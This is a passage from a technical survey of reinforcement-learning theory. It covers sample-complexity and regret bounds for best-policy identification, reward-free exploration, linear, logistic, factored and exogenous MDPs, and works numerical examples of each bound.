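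### Reaching the lower bound up to constants

Earlier methods for best-policy identification exceeded this lower bound by logarithmic factors in the size of the problem or in 1/ε. In October 2026 Zamir and colleagues removed these factors for small ε by applying the four steps to MORE-UCBVI, whose expected regret has no logarithm in its leading term. A bound on expected regret is enough because each run only has to succeed half the time. Writing $L = \log(2/\delta)$, they need at most a constant times

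$$\frac{H^3SA\,L}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^2L^2}{\varepsilon^2} + H^3S^3A\,\big(\log(eHSA)\big)^4L$$

episodes. The middle term comes from testing the candidates, and the last is MORE-UCBVI's burn-in, repeated in each run. The leading term dominates if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{S(\log(eHSA))^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta \ge e^{-HSA}.$$

The condition on δ hardly matters, since $e^{-HSA}$ is about $10^{-87}$ in the example. The condition on ε is strict, requiring a policy within 0.0025 of the optimum when an episode's return can be as high as 10. The leading term is then about 17 billion episodes at δ = 0.01, before constants.

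Zamir and colleagues note that the modified MVP can be the better starting point when ε is larger. Its regret bound has no burn-in term, so the conversion gives $H^3SAL/\varepsilon^2$ times the fifth power of a logarithm, plus the episodes used for testing. Ignoring constants, this bound is smaller in the example when ε is above about 0.36.

### Why a PAC guarantee does not give low regret

An agent that stops improving once its policy is within ε of optimal may lose almost ε in every later episode, so its regret grows linearly. If K is known in advance, the agent can choose ε to suit. Suppose it makes at most $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ mistakes, each of which costs at most H. Its regret is then at most

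$$\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \varepsilon K.$$

The best ε is of order $K^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$. In the example with a billion episodes, that regret is about 110 million, compared with 4.5 million at the minimax rate. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that no better conversion exists, because some algorithms with a mistake bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ have regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

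Low regret doesn't limit the number of mistakes either. Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite mistake bound for small ε on every two-armed bandit. Suppose the arms succeed at rates 0.6 and 0.5. A finite bound at ε = 0.05 means that, with high probability, the agent pulls the worse arm at most some fixed number of times. If that arm's rate were instead 0.7, there would still be a small but positive probability that its first pulls turn out as they would have at 0.5 and the agent never pulls it again. The agent would then lose an average of 0.1 per pull, so its expected regret would be linear.

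### Uniform-PAC

A mistake bound that holds for all ε at once solves both problems, provided the regret bound needs to hold only with high probability. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with loss above ε is below a polynomial in 1/ε (and the other quantities) for every ε > 0 simultaneously.

Such an agent converges to optimal play, since for each ε only finitely many episodes lose more than ε. Low regret also follows. Suppose $N_\varepsilon \le C/\varepsilon^2$ for every ε, and sort the losses of K episodes from largest to smallest. If the n-th largest loss is above ε, at least n episodes lose more than ε, so $n \le C/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{C/n}$. The n-th largest loss is therefore at most $\sqrt{C/n}$, and

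$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) \le \sum_{n=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac Cn} \le 2\sqrt{CK}.$$

A bound at a single ε only limits how many losses lie above that level, so all the others could sit just below it.

UCBVI is not uniform-PAC because its bonus contains the logarithm of the number of episodes. That logarithm keeps growing in an endless run, which makes the agent try every action infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm UBEV replaces it with an iterated logarithm, in a bonus of order

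$$H\sqrt{\frac{2\log\log n + \log(18HSA/\delta)}{n}}$$

after n visits. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this is about the slowest growth for which a confidence bound can hold at every n. In the example with δ = 0.01, the numerator rises only from 18.0 to 19.4 between a million and a trillion visits.

Up to logarithms, UBEV's mistake bound is of order $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ for small ε, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{H^4SAK} + H^2S^3A^2$, also up to logarithms, and the leading term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. In a brief simulation on random problems, UBEV learned faster than a version of UCBVI that differed from it essentially only in the logarithm.

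### The best explorer is not the best earner

Converting a good regret bound into a sample complexity bound is nearly optimal in the worst case, but on a particular problem it can require far more episodes than necessary. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a two-step example. In the first state, the better action leads to state y with probability 1 − p and to state z with probability p, while the worse action always leads to z. The agent has to find the best action in both y and z, where the gap between good and bad actions is 0.1.

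An agent with low regret mostly takes the better first action, so it reaches z in only about pK of K episodes. With p = 0.01, it needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/(p\cdot0.1^2) = 10{,}000\log(1/\delta)$ episodes to learn what to do there. An agent that can sacrifice reward while learning can go to z on purpose, and needs only about $100\log(1/\delta)$ visits to each state.

The saving matters only to someone who wants a nearly optimal policy. A wrong choice in z lowers the value of the returned policy by just p × 0.1 = 0.001, so an agent with ε = 0.01 can ignore z. The larger saving in Wagenmaker and colleagues' example also depends on a small ε. There, every method based on low regret needs at least on the order of $S\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ episodes, while theirs needs a number polynomial in S however small ε is, so the difference is exponential in S only when ε is exponentially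 small in S.

Their algorithm, MOCA, treats every state as a separate bandit and works backwards. It first finds good actions for the last step. For each earlier step, it tries each action, follows it with the actions already found, and records the reward it collects. To learn how to reach a state, it runs EULER with a reward of 1 for arriving there. Learning to reach the states adds only a lower-order term to the number of episodes.

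MOCA also learns a state less accurately when the state is harder to reach. If no policy reaches a state with probability above W, an error of ε/W there lowers the value of a policy by at most ε. Learning A actions to that accuracy takes about $AW^2/\varepsilon^2$ visits, or $AW/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A state that is a hundred times harder to reach therefore needs about a hundredth as many episodes.

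If every state has a unique best action and ε is small enough, MOCA's sample complexity is governed by

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\max_\pi\,\min_{s,a}\;\Delta_h(s,a)^2\;w_h^\pi(s,a)\Big]^{-1},$$

where $w_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy π visits the pair at step h. For the best action in a state, $\Delta_h$ here means the gap to the second-best action. The exploring policy π may earn nothing at all. MOCA needs this many episodes times $H^2\log(1/\delta)$, up to logarithms, plus lower-order terms. In the worst case its guarantee is a factor of $H^2$ above the lower bound, so on problems without hidden states like z the conversion from regret has the better guarantee.

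### Sampling a model that disagrees

The allocation problem of Graves and Lai, from the previous section, looks for the cheapest set of tests when each test costs the regret it adds. In best-policy identification, every episode costs the same whatever it earns. The counterpart for an MDP M is

$$\Gamma_M = \max_\pi\;\min_{M'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(M(\pi),M'(\pi)\big),$$

where the alternatives M′ and the divergence are those of the allocation problem. It is the value of a game in which an explorer picks a policy to gather evidence and an opponent picks the alternative that is hardest to rule out. Every algorithm that finds the exact optimum with probability 1 − δ needs at least $\log(1/(2.4\delta))/\Gamma_M$ episodes on average.

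*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, by Cyrille Kone and Kevin Jamieson, introduces PIPS, an algorithm that reaches this rate as δ goes to zero. Whereas PSRL plays the best policy of a sampled model, PIPS first computes the best policy for its current estimates, then samples models from a widened posterior until it finds one in which that policy isn't optimal. The agent uses this challenger model only to direct exploration, rewarding itself for visiting the states and actions where the challenger and the estimates differ most and adjusting its exploring policy accordingly. It also visits randomly chosen state-action pairs in a shrinking share of episodes, in case its early estimates are misleading.

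The agent stops when a long enough series of posterior draws contains no challenger. Counting each observation as a fraction η of one widens the posterior, which makes challengers easier to find and reduces the number of draws the test needs. That number grows roughly like $(1/\delta)^\eta$, compared with about 1/δ for an ordinary posterior.

Each episode takes on the order of $HS^2A$ operations, apart from repeated draws, whereas some earlier methods had to list all $A^{HS}$ policies. Kone and Jamieson tested PIPS against PSRL and two other algorithms on RiverSwim, a combination lock and a problem modelled on Wagenmaker and colleagues' example. Its advantage was largest on the last problem, where the best first action reaches some states with exponentially small probability.

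The theorem covers exact identification with a unique optimal policy and normally distributed rewards, and it applies only in the limit of small δ. It doesn't show how the number of episodes depends on S, A and H at an ordinary confidence such as 95%, and the version for ε > 0 has weaker guarantees. The worst-case conversion from regret is still safer to use in those cases.

### Exploring before there is a reward

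Designers often adjust a reward function several times before an agent behaves as they want, and running a new learning phase for each version wastes data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores for K episodes without any reward. It then receives any number of reward functions and must compute a policy within ε of optimal for each, using only the data it has already collected.

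In their method, the agent learns to reach each state at each step by running EULER with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then collects data by running randomly chosen policies from those it learned, estimates the transitions and plans. It can neglect any state that no policy reaches with probability above $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most HS combinations of step and state, and each can affect the total reward by at most H, so neglecting these states changes the value of a policy by at most ε/2.

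The method needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for small ε, up to logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least order $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even if transitions are the same at every step. With one known reward function, that setting requires only order $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, so not knowing the reward increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S.

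A reward-free learner collects its data before it sees the reward, so its estimated transitions have to be accurate for every value function, as in UCRL2. In the earlier example with 100 next states, that would take 64 times as much data as accuracy for one fixed function. UCRL2 could avoid needing this extra data with a better analysis and a smaller bonus, but a reward-free learner can't.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a simpler method, RF-UCRL, which is close to Fiechter's algorithm of 1994. For each step, state and action, the agent keeps an upper bound on the error of its value estimate for any policy under any reward function. It computes the bounds by backward induction, as UCBVI would compute values if every reward were zero and only the bonuses remained. It plays the actions with the largest bounds and stops once the bound at the start of the episode is at most ε/2. The estimates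 for the true optimal policy and for the one the agent returns are then each off by at most ε/2, so the returned policy is within ε. The number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + S\Big),$$

up to logarithms. Here S is added to log(1/δ) instead of multiplying it. At δ = 0.01, the extra S makes the bound about 3 times as large with ten states and about 218 times as large with a thousand.

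Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies when the agent must be ready for a number of reward functions exponential in S. If the agent only has to be ready for N of them, on the order of $H^5SA\log N\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, according to a 2020 result that Kaufmann and colleagues cite. The factor for N reward functions is log N, which is about 3 for twenty functions and doesn't depend on the number of states.

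## Linear MDPs: regret that does not depend on the number of states

Every tabular bound so far grows with S, and the optimal rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ is informative only after about HSA episodes. A robot arm with six joints, each measured to one of 100 positions, has $10^{12}$ states. With ten actions and ten steps per episode, HSA is $10^{14}$, so the bound is uninformative for any feasible run. A better algorithm can't improve the rate, because in the tree family what the agent learns at one leaf is useless at every other leaf. When an agent rarely sees the same state twice, it can learn only if experience in one state carries over to others.

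### Features instead of a table

In a linear MDP, the agent knows a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ for every state and action, a list of d numbers with length at most 1. For each step h there are unknown vectors $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h(s')$, also with d entries, such that

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

A linear MDP is easiest to picture when the features are mixture weights, so that each action draws its next state from a mixture of d prototype distributions. Suppose d = 2, and the value of the next state averages 3 under one prototype and 7 under the other. An agent that knows these averages can predict that an action with weights (0.2, 0.8) leads to an average next value of 6.2, even if it has never tried that action. A tabular problem is the special case with d = SA, in which each state–action pair has its own prototype.

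Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this assumption because it makes the Q-function of every policy linear in the features. Substituting the two formulas into the Bellman equation gives

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h + \sum_{s'}\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s') = \phi(s,a)^\top w_h^\pi, \qquad w_h^\pi = \theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V_{h+1}^\pi(s').$$

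The $d$ numbers in $w_h^\pi$ determine $Q_h^\pi$ everywhere. The same step works for any function in place of $V_{h+1}^\pi$, including an optimistic agent's value estimates, which are not themselves linear. The prototypes may be spread over infinitely many states, so no agent can learn them in full from a finite run, but it needs only the average of each value function it uses under each prototype.

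### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm is LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before episode k, the agent works backwards through the steps h = H, …, 1. The vector $\phi_i$ contains the features of the state and action at step h of episode i.

1. Form the d × d matrix $\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{i<k}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Fit the weights $w_h$ by ridge regression, which means least squares with a penalty on large weights. The targets are the observed rewards plus the estimated values of the next states:

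$$w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i<k}\phi_i\big[r_h^i + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)\big].$$

3. Add a bonus and cap the result:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top w_h + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\Big\}, \qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a).$$

The agent then plays the episode, taking the action with the largest $Q_h$ in each state. It computes $Q_h$ only at the states it visits and at the next states in its record, so it never fills in a table.

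The quantity $m = 1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ is the effective number of observations in the direction φ, so the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt m$. In a tabular problem, m is the visit count plus 1. With shared features, m can be large even for an action the agent has never tried. Suppose the agent has 100 observations with features (1, 0) and four with features (0, 1). An untried action with features (0.5, 0.5) then has m ≈ 19 and a bonus of 0.23β, compared with 0.10β for (1, 0) and 0.45β for (0, 1). These bonuses are called elliptical because feature vectors with equal bonuses form an ellipsoid.

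The proof follows the one for UCBVI. Without noise in the transitions, the regression would return the correct weights, apart from a small bias from the penalty, and the estimate would be right even for state-action pairs the agent has never tried. If β is of order dH times a logarithm, the noise adds an error of at most $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ with high probability. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus a smaller noise term.

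To add up the bonuses, Jin and colleagues track the determinant of $\Lambda_h$. Each observation multiplies it by $1+\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$. It starts at 1 and never exceeds $(1+K)^d$, so at each step the terms $\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$ add up to at most $2d\log(1+K)$ over all episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their square roots over all steps and episodes add up to at most $H\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K)}$. Multiplying by β gives regret of order

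$$dH\cdot H\sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K},$$

up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues write this as $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$.

This rate does not depend on the number of states or actions. With d = 10 and H = 10, it drops below HK after 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If someone found ten suitable features for the robot arm, those 100,000 episodes would replace the $10^{14}$ of the tabular bound. The tabular rate is still lower on small problems, where SA is below $d^3H$, which here is 10,000 state–action pairs.

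### Where the extra factor comes from

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2021) proved that regret of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ is unavoidable. The regret bound for LSVI-UCB is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, attribute the extra $\sqrt{d}$ and the extra $\sqrt{H}$ to different causes.

The $\sqrt H$ has the same source as in the simple version of UCBVI, a bonus that ignores the variance of the next value.

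The extra $\sqrt d$ arises because the value estimates depend on the data. If the value function were fixed in advance, a β of order $H\sqrt d$ would cover the regression error. Since $V_{h+1}$ is not fixed, Jin and colleagues prove their bound for every value function that the algorithm could produce. Each of these functions is determined by d weights and by the matrix in the bonus, which has about $d^2$ entries. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover them all up to a small error is therefore of order $d^2$, which raises β to $H\sqrt{d^2} = dH$. The weights alone would contribute only order d, so the excess comes from the exploration bonus.

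The lower bound also requires very many actions. For the one-step case with action sets that may change from round to round, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) proves that the optimal rate is $d^{3/4}\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, if the number of actions is polynomial in $d$. The optimal rate reaches $d\sqrt K$ only with exponentially many actions. The paper's algorithms have to track an exponentially large family of candidates, and nobody knows a computationally efficient algorithm with the same guarantee.

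### LSVI-UCB++: weights and rare updates

He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, remove both parts of the excess with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. It was the first computationally efficient one to reach the optimal rate up to logarithms. (An earlier algorithm, ELEANOR, has regret of the same order, but Neu and Pike-Burke note that it requires solving a complex optimisation problem in every episode.)

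To remove the $\sqrt H$, the agent weights each past observation by $1/\bar\sigma^2$, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is a high estimate of the variance of the next value, never below H. Observations with noisy targets then count for less. With β of order $\sqrt d$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the features, as in UCBVI:

$$\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\bar\sigma^2}\cdot\sqrt{dH} \;\approx\; \sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{H^2K}\cdot\sqrt{dH} = d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

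The variances add up to order $H^2K$, as before, and the minimum of $H$ at each of the $HK$ steps adds another $H^2K$, which doesn't change the order.

To remove the $\sqrt d$, He and colleagues split the agent's value estimate $V^k$ into the optimal value function $V^*$ and the difference $V^k-V^*$. Because $V^*$ is fixed, it requires no covering argument. The difference still requires one, but its variance shrinks as the agent learns. The agent bounds that variance by computing a pessimistic value estimate alongside the optimistic one, much as EULER does.

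The agent sets each observation's weight once and reuses it in every later regression, even though the value estimates change, so the variance bound has to hold for all later estimates. It does if the estimates never rise, so the agent always keeps the minimum of the new estimate and the old one. But a minimum over K functions takes K times as many parameters to describe, which would make the covering argument fail.

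He et al. solve this by updating the estimates only when the determinant of the weighted matrix has doubled at some step. The number of updates is at most about dH multiplied by a logarithm, or roughly 2,000 in a million episodes for d = H = 10. The logarithm of the number of functions to cover is then of order $dH\cdot d^2 = d^3H$, and the agent compensates by multiplying its bound on the variance of the difference by the same factor.

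The resulting regret is at most

$$d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^7H^8,$$

up to logarithms. The second term is enormous. With d = H = 10 it is $10^{15}$, so the bound is trivial for the first $10^{14}$ episodes and doesn't beat the one for LSVI-UCB until about $10^{23}$. The result settles the optimal rate for large K. For any run that someone could carry out, the older guarantee is the better one.

Hu and colleagues were the first to claim the optimal rate. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB+, also weights the regression by variance and splits off $V^*$, but to keep the variance bound valid it adds an "over-optimistic" value function, meant to lie above the ordinary estimates of all later episodes. He and colleagues found that the last step of the proof requires an inequality between two ordinary estimates, which doesn't follow from what was proved about the over-optimistic one. Hu and colleagues now open their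 paper with an erratum acknowledging the error, and have repaired the algorithm with He and colleagues' rare updates. They credit the result to He and colleagues and to Alekh Agarwal, Yujia Jin and Tong Zhang, who independently found a different algorithm.

### Well-separated actions

On a fixed problem whose smallest gap is $\Delta_{\min}$, the regret of these algorithms grows only logarithmically with K. Jiafan He and colleagues proved in 2021 that LSVI-UCB has expected regret of order $d^3H^5/\Delta_{\min}$, up to logarithms. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* lowers this to

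$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta_{\min}} + d^6H^5$$

for a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++.

The proof counts regret only from the first mistake in each episode, since the steps before it add none. Let $L$ be the number of episodes with a mistake and $X$ the total amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its own policy from those first mistakes onwards. Each of these episodes adds at least $\Delta_{\min}$ to $X$, so $L\Delta_{\min}\le X$. Applying the worst-case analysis to only these parts of the episodes gives $X \lesssim d\sqrt{H^3L} + d^6H^5$. Replacing $L$ by $X/\Delta_{\min}$ and solving for $X$ gives the bound.

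The new bound improves on the old one only if $\Delta_{\min}$ is small. For d = H = 10, the term $d^6H^5$ alone is $10^{11}$, which is more than the entire old bound unless $\Delta_{\min}$ is below about $1/d^3 = 0.001$.

The same paper proves two lower bounds. Every algorithm that keeps adding elliptical bonuses to ridge regression, a class that includes LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++, has regret of at least order $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$ on some linear MDP once K is large enough. For arbitrary algorithms, the lower bound is of order $dH^3\log K/\Delta_{\min}$. The factor $H^3$ is therefore unavoidable, but a different kind of exploration might remove a factor of d. As in the problem with 50 rooms, the elliptical bonuses may be wasteful.

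*Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and doesn't grow with K. This is consistent with the logarithmic lower bound on expected regret, because converting the constant bound into a bound on expected regret introduces a dependence on log K.

### Computing time

LSVI-UCB recomputes the regression targets of all past episodes every time the agent's value estimates change. This takes on the order of $d^2AHK^2$ operations in total, and the agent has to store the features of every action in every state it has visited. LSVI-UCB++ updates the estimates rarely and takes on the order of $d^4H^3AK$ operations. With d = H = A = 10 and a million episodes, that is $10^{14}$ operations instead of $10^{16}$, ignoring constants.

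Neither figure depends on S, but both are proportional to A, because the agent compares all the actions in a state. Both algorithms are therefore too slow to run on problems with exponentially many actions, which are the problems where the one-step results suggest the rate $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ is necessary.

The results above assume fixed rewards. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) studies losses that an opponent may change, a setting that a later section covers.

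### When the features are wrong

Real transitions are rarely exactly linear in any short list of features. Suppose that every reward is within ζ of a linear function and every next-state distribution is within ζ of a linear one in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Jin and colleagues prove that LSVI-UCB, with a bonus enlarged to allow for ζ, then has regret of at most

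$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K} + \zeta dH^2K,$$

up to logarithms. The additional term never stops growing. With d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, it amounts to a loss of 1 per episode out of a possible 10, and with ζ = 0.01 the guarantee is empty.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to results collected in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024), an agent whose features are off by ε can find a policy within order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of the optimum from polynomially many samples if a simulator lets it sample any state and action, but getting closer takes a number of samples exponential in d.

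The way one measures the error also matters. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* restates a 2019 theorem by Simon Du and colleagues for the case where each single transition probability is within ζ of its linear value. Finding a policy within 1/2 of the optimum can then take of order

$$\min\big\{S,\;2^H,\;e^{d\zeta^2/16}\big\}$$

episodes. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' theorem, because small errors in single probabilities can add up to a large total variation. If an action can lead to 1,000 states with probability 0.001 each, an error of 0.001 in each probability is as large as the probabilities themselves. (An agent that assumes only that the optimal Q-function is linear can also need exponentially many episodes, as the next section explains.)

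*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) studies a milder case where the model may be badly wrong for bad policies but becomes accurate as the policy approaches the optimum. The term linear in $K$ then disappears, and regret grows only like $\sqrt K$. This case is plausible if someone chose the features from data on competent behaviour.

### Logistic transitions

One reason why linear models fit badly is that $\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$ has to be a probability for every state and action. It can't be negative, and it has to add up to 1 over all next states. Multinomial logistic MDPs guarantee this by construction. Their features $\phi(s'\mid s,a)$ also depend on the next state, as in linear mixture MDPs, a related model for which there are also regret bounds for PSRL. The transition probabilities are

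$$P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(\phi(s'\mid s,a)^\top\theta_h\big)}{\sum_{s''}\exp\big(\phi(s''\mid s,a)^\top\theta_h\big)},$$

where the sum runs over the states that the action can reach and $\theta_h$ is an unknown vector of d numbers.

Before 2026, the best algorithms for this model had regret of order $dH^2\sqrt K$, and the best lower bound was of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, replace the upper bound with $dH^2\bar\sigma\sqrt K$, up to logarithms and a factor for the size of $\theta_h$. Here

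$$\bar\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{HK}\sum_{k,h}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(V_{h+1}^*(s')\mid s_h^k,\pi^*\big)}{H^2}$$

is the average variance of the next optimal value in the states that the agent visits, if it took the optimal action there, as a share of $H^2$. It is at most 1/4, so the bound is never worse than the old one. It is much smaller if the optimal actions have nearly certain outcomes, or if all the states they may lead to are about equally good.

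Boudart and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $dH^2\bar\sigma\sqrt K$ and conclude that their upper bound is optimal. The hard problems in that proof have $\bar\sigma$ of order $1/\sqrt H$, so both bounds are of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$. This confirms the rate at that level of variance, but it doesn't show that any problem forces regret of order $dH^2\sqrt K$. In the worst case over all problems, a gap of $\sqrt H$ remains between the upper and lower bounds.

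The method is also harder to run than LSVI-UCB. An additive bonus would have to assume the full range H of the next value and would lose the dependence on $\bar\sigma$, so at every update the agent instead searches a set of plausible parameters for the most favourable one. This problem is non-concave, and Boudart and colleagues solve it only approximately, by moving to a local maximum. If the search misses the true maximum, the estimates may not be optimistic, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also requires an initial phase of pure exploration. For d = 10 and actions with at least two possible outcomes, the formula for its length gives at least $8\times10^{17}$ episodes, before including logarithmic factors. Much shorter phases were enough in Boudart and colleagues' simulations, and they suspect that the phase isn't needed at all.

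## Factored problems and general model classes: which structure is enough

Linear features let an agent apply experience from one state to others, but someone must supply good features. Other kinds of structure also make regret polynomial in small parameters, but one assumption that looks only slightly weaker than the linear MDP assumption leaves learning exponentially slow.

### Many small blocks

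In a factored MDP, the state is a list of m variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few entries of the current state and action, called its scope. Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a home robot, whose vacuuming has no effect on the state of the table. If $x[I_i]$ stands for the entries in the scope of variable i, the transition probabilities are

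$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^m P_i\big(s'[i]\,\big|\,x[I_i]\big).$$

In one example, ten machines form a ring, and each is good, worn or broken. At every step the agent chooses which machines to service. A machine's next condition depends on its current condition, the condition of the machine before it and whether the agent services it. The problem has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, or about 60 million state–action pairs, but each machine's scope has only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Each step also gives the agent an observation about all ten machines.

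Let $X_i$ be the number of combinations in the scope of variable i. Tian and colleagues' algorithm F-EULER, a factored version of EULER, has regret of at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{H^2X_iK},$$

up to logarithms, for large K and transitions that are the same at every step. With a single block this is the usual rate $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. For the machines, with H = 10 and without constants or logarithms, the two rates compare as follows.

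| | One joint table | Ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations to learn | 60 million | 180 |
| Regret | $78{,}000\sqrt K$ | $424\sqrt K$ |
| Episodes until the rate falls below HK | 60 million | 1,800 |

Designing the exploration bonus is harder than in UCBVI. The obvious choice, one Hoeffding bonus per variable, breaks the proof of optimism, because the errors in the separate estimates multiply. For two variables,

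$$\hat P_1\hat P_2 - P_1P_2 = (\hat P_1-P_1)P_2 + P_1(\hat P_2-P_2) + (\hat P_1-P_1)(\hat P_2-P_2).$$

In each of the first two terms, averaging $V^*$ over the other variable with its true probabilities gives a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Tian and colleagues cover the last term with an extra bonus of order $H\sqrt{S_iS_j/(N_iN_j)}$ for each pair of variables, where $S_i$ is the number of values of variable $i$. This extra bonus shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, so it only lengthens the burn-in. In the example with a million episodes and δ = 0.01, however, the bonus of their simpler algorithm, F-UCBVI, stays above $H$ until each combination has been visited about 23,000 times, which takes about 41,000 episodes.

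No single lower bound holds for all factored problems. For instance, if the agent's actions never affect the transitions, not knowing the transitions adds no regret. But suppose every variable has at least three values and depends on itself and on at least one part of the action, as the machines do. Then every algorithm has regret of at least order $\max_i\sqrt{H^2X_iK}$ on some problem with that structure. The upper bound has a sum instead of a maximum, so the two can differ by a factor of m, which is 10 here. Tian and colleagues treat this as a logarithmic factor, since m is at most $\log_2 S$.

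Factored structure reduces the number of episodes the agent needs, but not the computing time. Backward induction still runs over the full state space, which takes about $3.6\times10^{13}$ operations each time the agent replans how to service ten machines, and F-EULER needs ten times as many. The agent also has to know in advance which variables depend on which.

### When the agent cannot influence what it does not know

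A shop knows that tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus its order minus its sales. It doesn't know what demand will be, but its orders don't affect demand. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies such problems, which it calls exogenous MDPs. One part of the state, such as demand or a market price, evolves by itself as a Markov chain. The rest responds to the agent's actions in a way the agent already knows, and the agent also knows the rewards.

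Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give an algorithm called ExAVI for nearly the same setting. It counts the transitions of the exogenous part, plugs the estimated probabilities into backward induction and plays the resulting policy, without any bonus. Write $S_{\rm ex}$ for the number of exogenous states and $S_{\rm con}$ for the number of controllable ones. The regret, up to logarithms, is at most

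$$H^2\sqrt{S_{\rm ex}K} + H^3S_{\rm ex}^2,$$

whereas UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus has a leading term of $H^2\sqrt{S_{\rm ex}S_{\rm con}AK}$. One of their test problems, selling a block of shares over a day, has 1,000 prices, 101 inventory levels and 101 actions, so the leading term is 101 times smaller.

To see why the agent can do without exploration, let $\hat V$ denote values in its estimated model and split the regret of episode k into three parts:

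$$V^*-V^{\pi^k} = \big(V^*-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^k}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^k}-V^{\pi^k}\big).$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\pi^k$ is the best policy in the estimated model. The last part is the model's error on the policy the agent plays, for which it collects data. The first part is the model's error on the optimal policy. In an ordinary MDP, the agent may never visit the states where that error arises, which is why UCBVI relies on optimism. In an exogenous MDP, the model's only errors concern the exogenous chain, which visits the same states whatever the agent does. In their proof, Liang and colleagues compare the agent's episode with an imagined one that follows the optimal policy through the same sequence of demands or prices.

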